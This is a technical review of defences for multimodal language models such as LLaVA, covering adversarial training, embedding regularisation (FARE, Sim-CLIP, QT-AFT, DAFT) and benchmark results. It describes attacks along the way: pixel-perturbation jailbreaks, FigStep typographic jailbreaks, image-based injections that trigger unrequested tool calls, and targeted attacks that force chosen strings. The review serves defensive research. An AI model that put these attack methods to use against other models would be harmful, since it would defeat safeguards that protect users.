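# Adversarial training, embedding regularisation and multi-agent verification as defences for multimodal language models

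## How multimodal models are attacked and how defences are tested

A multimodal language model, or multimodal model, takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and operate software. Each type of input gives attackers another way to manipulate the model. Faint changes to an image's pixels can make a model describe something that is not there, and a model that refuses a typed request may answer the same request when it appears as text in an image.

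Research on defences falls into three broad families. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to behave correctly on the attacked inputs. Embedding regularisation adds a training penalty that keeps the model's internal vectors for an attacked input close to those for the clean original. Multi-agent verification uses separate models, or one model in separate roles, to check inputs, answers or messages before they take effect. A defence from any family may do well against the attacks its designers had in mind, but it is much harder to establish whether it works against other attacks.

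Most of the evidence concerns visual inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio.

### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is the usual example of how these models work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from two existing networks and one small new one. The vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. It cuts an image into square patches and turns them into vectors. The language model is Vicuna, an open chat model. Between them sits the projector, which in the original LLaVA is a single matrix W:

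$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is CLIP and $Z_v$ is the set of vectors that CLIP produces. Multiplying $Z_v$ by $W$ gives $H_v$, a sequence of vectors, each the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents an image, a piece of text or a token, and a token is a word or part of a word. Vicuna takes in $H_v$ together with the embeddings of the user's words and generates its answer one token at a time. It therefore processes the image as a series of extra tokens, which need not match any word in its vocabulary.

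LLaVA-1.5, the version used in most of the experiments below, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, one image becomes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. LLaVA is old and far behind the best commercial models, but its weights are public and its design is simple. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents it as the minimal template for joining an encoder to a language model.

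Liu, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 image-caption pairs and changed only W. In the second, they used 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images, and changed both W and Vicuna. They never changed CLIP, so LLaVA inherits any weaknesses CLIP has. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the vision encoder as the primary target of adversarial attacks, because errors in its vectors spread through the rest of the system.

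The training also weakens some of the language model's existing safety. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent the same harmful text questions, without images, to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5. Vicuna complied with 9.5% of the unsafe questions in the XSTest benchmark, and LLaVA with 26.5%. Part of the cause was LLaVA's training data, in which Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 247 unsafe examples. Retraining without them lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%.

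### Why images are easier to attack than text

A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if each input number rose slightly. Every operation between a pixel and LLaVA's answer is smooth enough to have a gradient, so a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights, can compute the gradient for all pixels at once and change each one slightly in the direction that helps the attack. Text cannot be adjusted this way because each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two entries. The gradient usually points towards a vector that matches no token, so the attacker has to try substituting tokens instead.

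In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) let two existing text attacks change up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase. Neither attack succeeded in more than 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they built a set of test problems on the small model GPT-2, each with a solution already found by brute force. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, or 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens. Since the attacks failed on most problems known to be solvable, their low success rate on Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness.

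The same researchers' pixel attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA and on two similar open models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter. Their criterion for success was lenient, since a toxic phrase anywhere in the output counted, and they set no tight limit on the size of the perturbation. The perturbations were still small, and smallest for LLaVA.

Within months, newer attacks on text were combining gradients with random search, so *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) called the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock". Attacking through text still took much more effort than attacking through images, though. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) ran one of these newer attacks on a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2. It took 128,000 queries and succeeded on at most 10% of the questions in each of three topics.

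A black-box attacker sees only a model's answers and cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can still compute a perturbation on a public model, which may also work on the closed one. Jain and colleagues cite a research team whose images, optimised against public vision encoders, made Google's Bard give wrong descriptions.

### Four kinds of attack

It helps to sort attacks by what the attacker wants, since a defence against one aim may do nothing about another.

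Some attackers alter an image so that the model misdescribes it when a user asks an ordinary question, either in any way (an untargeted attack) or in a way the attacker chose (a targeted attack). The change has to be hard to see because the user is the victim. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such perturbations badly damaged captions but only slightly damaged answers to specific questions, so the choice of task matters when testing. A question probably limits what can go wrong.

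Other perturbations aim to jailbreak the model, making it produce harmful content it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, who, as Carlini and colleagues point out, has no need for stealth. So limits on perturbation size are mostly a research convention for jailbreaks, although they are a real constraint on someone trying to fool another person's model. The surveys also describe single images that can jailbreak a model for many different requests.

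A typographic attack puts readable words in the image and needs no hidden perturbation. In FigStep, the best-known case, the image carries the harmful request as printed text while the typed prompt looks innocent. Gong and colleagues tested six open models and got prohibited content for 82.5% of harmful questions on average, against 44.8% when they typed the questions plainly. To check that the image channel itself was responsible, they also typed all the same words for a 50-question sample. The 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5 complied with 60% of the requests when they were typed and 92% when they were in the image. The model could read the words in the image, but its training to refuse did not extend to them. Inside the model, the vectors for harmless and prohibited questions formed separate groups when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were in images.

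In an injection attack, a third party puts an instruction in an image, as visible words or as a perturbation, and an honest user asks an assistant to process the image or a web page or email that contains it. Jain and colleagues describe experiments in which altered images made a model call tools, such as a calendar, that the user had never mentioned. Gong and colleagues contrast injection, where the image and the user's prompt are in a "power struggle", with FigStep, where they work together. Training a model to refuse harmful content offers little protection against injection, because an instruction to forward a message does not look harmful.

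### Adversarial training

The standard formula comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of training as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\mathrm{average}}\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for the correct output, and the average runs over all such pairs in the data. The loss L grows as the model's output departs from y. The perturbation δ must come from the set 𝒮, which usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight levels.

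The inner step (the "max") is an attack. With the weights fixed, it looks for the δ that raises the loss most. An exact answer is out of reach for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack computes the gradient and moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If any pixel has left its budget, the projection Π puts it back at the edge.

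Take an image of two pixels with brightness 100 and 200, a budget of 8/255 and a step α of 2/255. Suppose the loss is 0.50, and the gradient shows that brightening the left pixel by one level would raise the loss by 0.03, while brightening the right pixel by one level would lower it by 0.01. The signs are + and −, so one step moves the image from (100, 200) to (102, 198), and the loss rises by about 2 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.08, to 0.58. The budget allows 92 to 108 for the left pixel and 192 to 208 for the right, so the projection changes nothing yet. The attack then recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the signs stay the same, the fourth step reaches (108, 192). A fifth would give (110, 190), which the projection would return to (108, 192). The right pixel moves as far as the left, although it affects the loss a third as much, because the budget limits each pixel separately and moving one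 less would not let the other move more. A colour image 336 pixels square has 338,688 brightness values, so changes too small to see may together change the loss a lot.

In the outer step (the "min"), the developer trains the model as usual, but with the attacked image in place of the clean one. The developer keeps the correct output and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In the example, the weights shift so that (108, 192) gets the same label as (100, 200). Then the attack starts again against the new weights. This takes a lot of computation, because a seven-step attack adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to the one that updates the weights.

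Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier this way, with seven steps and a budget of 8/255, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture could reach 95.2% on clean images when trained on clean images alone, so the protection reduced clean performance, meaning performance on unattacked inputs.

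In a multimodal model, y may be a caption, an answer or a refusal, and developers can train the encoder, projector, language model or several at once. They can do without y if the loss measures how far an attack moves an image's embedding. In each case, if the loss were low for every δ in 𝒮, no attack from 𝒮 could succeed. However, PGD only estimates the worst case, and the formula guarantees nothing about inputs outside 𝒮.

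### Attacks outside the training distribution

An attack is out-of-distribution when its kind, strength or input channel did not occur in the defence's training. This can happen in six ways.

1. Larger budget. A model trained at 4/255 may meet an attack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacks passed 0.3. Some limit is unavoidable, since an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey.
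2. Other attack algorithm. Classifiers trained only on one-step attacks with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. The reverse case looked better: the CIFAR10 model trained on PGD did about as well against a different many-step attack (46.8%) as against PGD itself.
3. Other norm. A norm is a way to measure the size of a perturbation. The usual ℓ∞ norm caps the largest change to any pixel value, ℓ2 caps the combined size of all changes, and ℓ0 caps the number of changed values, which suits a small but glaring patch. The digit classifier, trained under ℓ∞, kept much of its accuracy under ℓ2.
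4. Other input channel. A defence trained on images may face an attack in text or sound, or the other way round. Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on text-only safety examples. The success rate of a simple text jailbreak fell from 78.3% to 8.9%, while that of FigStep went from 90.4% to 87.0%.
5. Attack by meaning instead of noise. The image contains no computed perturbation, and what it shows or spells out does the work.
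6. Adaptation to the defence. The attacker knows about the defence and designs around it. Against filters that look for text in images, Gong and colleagues made a FigStep variant that hides the words in a perturbation. It succeeded on 38% to 80% of questions, depending on the topic, against 38% to 86% for the plain version.

Developers can plan for some of these attacks more easily than others. Widening 𝒮, the set of perturbations allowed in training, will cover a larger budget or another norm, but it somewhat reduces performance on clean inputs. No sensible perturbation budget ε will cover a typographic image, because it is not a slightly altered copy of anything in the training set. Attackers who adapt to the defence are the hardest to plan for, and a stored collection of attack images cannot test for this adaptation.

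### Measures and benchmarks

The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result. This rate depends heavily on how success is judged. For FigStep against the 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, Gong and colleagues report 84.0%, Zong and colleagues 90.4%, and Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, 8.35%. Gong's team read the answers themselves and counted a question as a success if any of five tries worked. Zong's team counted every answer that contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense could count as a success. Luo's team used a different set of questions and judged the answers with Llama Guard. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the questions and the judge are the same.

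To test a defence against perturbations that cause wrong answers, researchers measure how well the model still performs ordinary tasks on perturbed images. For captioning, they mostly use CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It counts shared sequences of one to four words and gives rare sequences more weight. Papers usually multiply the score by 100, but it is not a percentage, and good captions can score above 100. For questions about images, researchers measure accuracy. On VQA-v2, a common question set, an answer earns full marks if at least three of ten human annotators gave it. Researchers also use both measures on clean images to check how much a defence lowers performance when there is no attack.

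Three collections of jailbreaks appear repeatedly in the literature. FigStep comes with 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics. The other two are larger and need to be read more carefully.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) pairs each of 1,680 questions, drawn from 13 scenarios, with three images, giving 5,040 pairs. The images are a generated picture of the harmful subject, the key phrase in print, and both together. Averaged over the scenarios, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 41.0% of the questions as plain text, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the printed phrase and 72.1% with both, so the printed words account for nearly all of the increase. The effect differs by scenario. In the five that concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, the model already answered 79% or more of the plain questions. In the other eight,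 which cover matters such as fraud, malware and physical harm, the mean rises from about 11% for plain text to about 56% with picture and phrase together. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a newer benchmark of 400 image-question pairs, uses the same eight categories. It reuses questions from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep but conveys the request through ordinary-looking scenes, which makes it a purer case of attack by meaning.

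JailBreakV-28K, by Luo and colleagues, contains 28,000 test cases built on 2,000 harmful requests. Of these, 8,000 are image attacks made with the methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The other 20,000 pair each of 5,000 text jailbreaks with four kinds of image: blank, random noise, a natural photograph and a generated picture. The choice of image hardly affects whether these text attacks succeed. Across ten open models they succeeded 50.5% of the time, and Luo and colleagues conclude that text attacks are stronger than image attacks. The comparison favours text attacks, because they chose the 5,000 jailbreaks from 89,940 candidates as those that had worked against the most language models, and they describe no such selection for the image attacks.

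The benchmark's make-up also affects how well its total score measures an image defence. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has a total score of 46.8%, and a defence that stopped all 8,000 image attacks but did nothing else would lower it only to about 44%.

### Safety fine-tuning and VLGuard

An alternative to adversarial training is to train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, which takes much less computation because there is no inner step that generates attacks. Zong and colleagues made the VLGuard dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an answer that explains the problem. Each harmless image comes with a safe instruction and an unsafe one, so the model has to take account of the request as well as the image. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 3,000 instruction-answer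 pairs.

A developer can mix VLGuard into the normal training data or fine-tune a finished model on it. When mixed in, it made up 0.3% of LLaVA's second-stage training data. Fine-tuning a finished model took less than an hour on two GPUs. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, this cut FigStep's success rate from 90.4% to zero and compliance with unsafe requests about harmless images from 87.5% to 0.9%. A simple text jailbreak still worked 13.1% of the time, down from 78.3%.

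An obvious danger of safety training is that the model refuses too much. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, and the original LLaVA answered 91.2% of them. After training on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training raised this to 80.8%.

The zero on FigStep is striking because VLGuard does not contain that attack. The memes and advertisements among the training images may partly explain it, since they often contain printed words. The training may also transfer more widely, as a model trained without any privacy examples still refused all the harmful privacy images in the test. Zong and colleagues designed their method for black-box attacks. When they tried a white-box attack that optimised image perturbations against the tuned models, harmful output rose again, though not to the level of the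 untuned models.

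## FARE: keeping attacked image embeddings close to the originals

Fine-tuning on VLGuard changes the language model but not CLIP, the vision encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead retrained only CLIP, so that a small perturbation would hardly move an image's embedding. They then put the new encoder into already trained multimodal models without changing any other part. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), is the starting point for embedding regularisation in these models, and researchers were still using it as a baseline in October 2026.

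### TeCoA and its two flaws

An earlier method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), made CLIP more robust as an image classifier. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings in the same vector space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the phrases can describe any class, CLIP can sort images into classes it was never trained to recognise, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

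Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, attacked images during training and tuned the image encoder to match each one with the phrase for its class. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, z the attacked image and $t_y$ the phrase for the correct class. The sum runs over the phrases for all classes. The loss falls as the image's embedding becomes more similar to that of the correct phrase and less similar to those of the others. TeCoA raised CLIP's accuracy under attack by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 15 other datasets.

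Schlarmann and colleagues saw two problems with using such an encoder in a multimodal model. The first is that the training involves only the phrases for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can badly distort the embeddings of everything else. The second is that a cosine does not depend on the length of the vectors. Suppose training changes an image's embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Its angle to every phrase stays the same, and so does TeCoA's loss. A multimodal model, however, uses the raw vectors, and a single-matrix projector would pass on vectors twice as long as those the language model had learned to use. Retraining the projector could fix this, but it would not undo the distortion of other classes.

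### The FARE loss

FARE drops the text and uses the original encoder as the teacher:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{z \,\in\, B_\varepsilon(x)} \left\| \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) - \phi(z) \right\|^2$$

Here x is a clean image, $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of versions of x within the perturbation budget ε, z is one of those versions, φ is the encoder in training, and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The loss is the largest squared distance an attacker can create between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If an embedding changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, so this loss does penalise a change in length.

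In each round of training, the frozen encoder computes embeddings for a batch of clean images. PGD then takes ten steps of 1/255 to push the new encoder's output for each image away from the original embedding. The developer updates the new encoder's weights to move its output for the attacked image back toward that embedding. The new encoder cannot lower the loss by giving every image the same vector, because the frozen encoder supplies a different target for each image.

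Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two passes over ImageNet without its labels, with about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They trained one version with a budget of 2/255 and one with 4/255, called FARE-2 and FARE-4 here, along with matching TeCoA-2 and TeCoA-4 models. Because they had chosen the training settings using FARE's loss, they checked that these settings did not handicap TeCoA. On a smaller CLIP encoder, their TeCoA classified 70.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, against 54.6% for the version Mao and colleagues had released.

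If training brings the loss close to zero, the new encoder can replace the original in an existing model without changes to the projector or language model. The loss is the largest embedding distance across all versions of an image that the budget allows, including the clean image. A loss near zero therefore means that clean images get nearly the same embeddings as before.

In practice the loss stays well above zero. On 500 ImageNet images, an attack of 4/255 moved the original CLIP's embeddings by a mean squared distance of 903.8. The same attack left FARE-4's embeddings 81.9 from the originals, but its embeddings of clean images were already 47.6 away. TeCoA-4's clean embeddings were much further from the originals, at 292.7.

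The loss covers only CLIP's class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, whereas LLaVA reads the patch vectors from the second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the tokens in the loss, but this took more memory and computation and brought no improvement. The loss therefore makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that the encoder will work in LLaVA without retraining. The evidence that it does is experimental.

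### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The paper's one theorem concerns zero-shot classification. It shows that if the tuned embedding $\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)$ stays near the original, the image's cosine similarity to any text t stays near its old value too:

$$\left|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))\right| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

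Suppose the original encoder maps an image to (3, 4), the tuned encoder maps it to (4, 3), and the text embedding is (1, 0). Both image embeddings have length 5. The image's cosine similarity with the text rises from 3/5 = 0.6 to 4/5 = 0.8, a change of 0.2. The two image embeddings are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the bound on this change is 2/5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.57.

The bound holds but is nearly three times the actual change. Half of the bound allows for a change in the embedding's length, which stays at 5 here. Without that allowance, the bound would be 0.28. The rest of the gap is because the embedding moves diagonally, and only the horizontal part of the movement affects the cosine with (1, 0).

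The proof works for any two vectors, so the same bound applies to the tuned encoder's embedding of an attacked image. But the guarantee is weak at the distances that training achieves. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, trained a smaller CLIP encoder with FARE and scaled all embeddings to length 1. On clean images, the mean squared distance from the original embeddings was 0.161, which means a typical distance of about 0.40. A step in the theorem's proof shows that an image's cosine with a text embedding can change by at most this distance. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, found that the average cosine between a clean ImageNet photograph and its own class phrase is 0.285. A change of 0.40 could eliminate that similarity, so the theorem explains the choice of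 loss better than it explains the results.

The direction in which an attack moves an image embedding matters as well as the distance. Among the methods Cui and colleagues compared, FARE had the smallest mean squared distance under attack (0.194), yet the attacked encoder kept only 39.7% of the original CLIP's correct predictions. Their own method, TRAG, allowed more movement (0.271) but kept 46.3%. They argue that FARE's loss penalises movement equally in all directions, although some directions affect an image's similarity to texts more than others. TRAG makes small changes to the word embeddings of class names, records the directions in which the text encoder's output moves, and penalises movement of the image embedding more heavily in those directions.

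### Captioning and question answering

In their 2024 experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and into OpenFlamingo, an open model that joins the same CLIP encoder to a different language model. The attacks were white-box and untargeted. For captions, they ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, against each of the five human captions in turn. They set aside images whose score had already collapsed and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. The attacked scores come from 500 images per dataset. For LLaVA, they found the following CIDEr scores on COCO captions and accuracies (%) on VQA-v2:

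| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, 2/255 | VQA-v2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

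The original model fails almost completely under a 2/255 attack, while every tuned encoder keeps a good part of its performance. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is clearest on clean images. Under attack, FARE is still clearly better on captions, but TeCoA-4 is slightly ahead of FARE-4 on questions. Even with FARE-4, an attack as strong as the one used in training cuts the caption score by 60%.

The results for OpenFlamingo were weaker. Under attack at 4/255, the average score over four datasets was 14.3 with FARE-4 and 13.7 with TeCoA-4, compared with 47.5 and 41.9 on clean images. Among the encoders trained at 2/255, FARE-2 scored lower than TeCoA-2 at this larger budget (11.9 compared with 13.3).

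These numbers depend heavily on the attack. On 200 COCO images, OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scored 67.9 under an earlier, single-stage attack at 2/255 and 30.4 under the new sequence of attacks. The new sequence took 40 minutes, while the earlier attack took about five hours.

Black-box attacks did little damage to LLaVA when it used FARE-4 as its encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images at 4/255 against OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP, then tested them on LLaVA. The images cut the original LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, although the two models share only their encoder. With FARE-4, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images. The test assumes that the attacker works from the original CLIP. FARE's weights are also public, so an attacker who guessed that a product used them could compute the perturbation on FARE instead.

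### Targeted attacks and jailbreaks

The paper's strongest results are against attacks meant to make the model produce a specific text. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six target strings, including a false claim about vaccines, a link to an unknown website and a command to send an email. For each string, they attacked 25 images with 10,000 steps of APGD and counted an attack as successful only if the exact string appeared in LLaVA's answer. With the original CLIP, all 150 attacks succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255. At 2/255, none succeeded against any tuned encoder. At 4/255, five succeeded against TeCoA-2, three against FARE-2 and none against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4.

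The long attack was necessary because a shorter one would have made every encoder look safer. With 500 steps at 2/255, only 59.3% of attacks succeeded even against the original CLIP. The criterion is also strict, since an answer that conveys the attacker's message in other words counts as a failed attack. The abstract's claim that such attacks are "no longer possible" therefore goes further than 150 attempts can show, though the difference from the original CLIP is very large. An attacker with the same budget can still make the captions much worse, as the untargeted tests showed, but can no longer easily control their content.

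For jailbreaks, Schlarmann and colleagues used an existing attack that optimises one image to make a model comply with harmful requests in general, then tested it with 40 typed requests. With the original CLIP, LLaVA complied with 12 requests when the image was clean, 24 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, 28 at 32/255 and 36 at 64/255. With FARE-4 the numbers were 13, 15, 16 and 23, and TeCoA-4 did about as well. Both encoders thus gave substantial protection at 64/255, which is 16 times the budget used in their training. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because better attacks could follow. FARE-4 removed much of the perturbation's effect, but LLaVA still complied with about as many harmful requests as before when the image was clean.

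### The loss of clean performance

FARE-4 lowered LLaVA's clean caption score on COCO by 11% and its accuracy on VQA-v2 by 8%. The loss was larger on TextVQA, a set of questions about written words in images, where accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were in a picture. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 on the POPE test. Accuracy on science questions with images fell only from 64.5% to 62.3%.

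As a standalone zero-shot classifier, the original CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 61.1% for FARE-4 and 54.2% for TeCoA-4. Some datasets had much larger losses. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE-4. Keeping the embeddings of ImageNet's mostly ordinary photographs close to the originals does not seem to preserve accuracy on very different images.

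FARE-2 is a milder choice, averaging 67.0% accuracy on the 13 datasets and scoring 80.8 on POPE, but it gives less protection at 4/255. Developers have to choose before training because the finished encoder has no setting to adjust.

### Sim-CLIP: comparing the encoder with itself

Later methods keep FARE's general plan and change what the encoder should match. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, removed the frozen original from the loss. The encoder in training processes both the clean image and the attacked one, giving the embeddings $R_c$ and $R_p$, and the loss rewards a small angle between them:

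$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p))\right]$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the training step treats that embedding as a constant. Each half of the loss therefore moves only one embedding towards the other. The fixed target is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder could get a perfect score by giving every image the same vector.

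Unlike FARE, Sim-CLIP ignores the length of embeddings and has no term that ties clean embeddings to the originals, on which LLaVA's projector depends. Only the brief training, two passes at a low learning rate, limits how far they drift. Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance works badly for vectors with many dimensions, and that it favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning. Neither objection is convincing, because FARE compares embeddings rather than pixels, and squared distance and cosine similarity agree on which vectors are close when the vectors have length 1 (the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine).

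In the Sim-CLIP tests, LLaVA scored 90.3 on COCO under an attack of 4/255 with the Sim-CLIP encoder trained at 4/255, and 83.5 with FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 40.9 for FARE-4 on the same task. The original CLIP also scored higher in the Sim-CLIP tests, at 13.5 compared with 3.1 in theirs, which suggests that the Sim-CLIP attack was weaker. Sim-CLIP may still be the better encoder, but its lead over FARE under a weak attack is poor evidence of how it would do under a strong one.

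### What captions add

FARE's training attack moves an embedding as far as it can in any direction, but an attacker who wants a wrong caption or answer will look for changes that affect the meaning. Waseda and colleagues therefore brought text back into training, using full captions instead of class labels. The multimodal model InternVL described each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. Their method, QT-AFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds a term that rewards the encoder for matching each attacked image with its own caption and not with the other captions in the batch.

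With the combined loss, which uses captions, the encoder trains on attacked images that match their captions less closely than those made with FARE's loss. Clean ImageNet photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.313 with their captions. Attacks computed with FARE's loss lowered this to 0.157, and attacks computed with the combined loss lowered it to 0.091.

With a medium-sized CLIP encoder and attacks of 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% accuracy on 16 zero-shot datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. On clean images, QT-AFT scored 51.6%, slightly above FARE's 50.3%. When Waseda and colleagues used class labels instead of captions but kept FARE's term, accuracy under attack was 23.3%, so most of the gain over FARE came from the captions.

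It is less clear which part of a caption helps. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered accuracy to 24.3%, and Waseda and colleagues conclude that descriptive words matter. But accuracy was 25.6% with captions reduced to their nouns, almost as high as with full captions.

On the larger encoder, the size that LLaVA uses, FARE scored slightly higher than QT-AFT under attack (25.5% to 24.7%), although QT-AFT was better on clean images. FARE's lead comes from one dataset, PCAM, which tests cancer detection in tissue images. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on it with and without the attack, as it would if it gave every image the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5%.

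Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, used COCO's captions, which people had written, and tested the result in LLaVA. Their method, DAFT, also adds a text term to FARE's. For each attacked image, it takes the true caption and the most similar wrong caption in the batch:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\left(\cos(\text{image}, \text{wrong}) - \cos(\text{image}, \text{true}) + 0.2,\; 0\right)$$

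If the attacked image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.25 with the wrong one, the loss is 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the similarity with the true caption is at least 0.2 higher than with the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also retrained FARE and TeCoA on COCO, which makes this comparison fairer than one between published encoders. At 4/255, LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 48.1 with DAFT and 45.2 with FARE. On Flickr30k, which none of the encoders had trained on, the scores were 17.3 and 16.1. DAFT still scored higher on COCO at 8/255, twice the training budget, with 30.6 against 28.3. On clean COCO images, it scored slightly lower than FARE, at 105.3 against 107.8.

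They also trained encoders with only one of the two terms. At 2/255, the average caption score was 30.1 with the text term alone, 39.2 with FARE's term alone and 41.5 with both. FARE's term therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and adding the text term improves the score modestly.

The text term is also sensitive to the choice of wrong caption. Using the least similar one instead of the most similar cut the average caption score to 6.7. Wang and colleagues explain that the encoder soon stops learning from such easy comparisons. But if the text term had only stopped having an effect, FARE's term should still have given a score near 39, so something else must have gone wrong. The studies also disagree about class labels. Adding them to FARE's term helped slightly in Waseda and colleagues' tests but cut the average caption score from 39.2 to 26.3 in Wang and colleagues' tests, perhaps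 because COCO's labels cover only 80 kinds of object.

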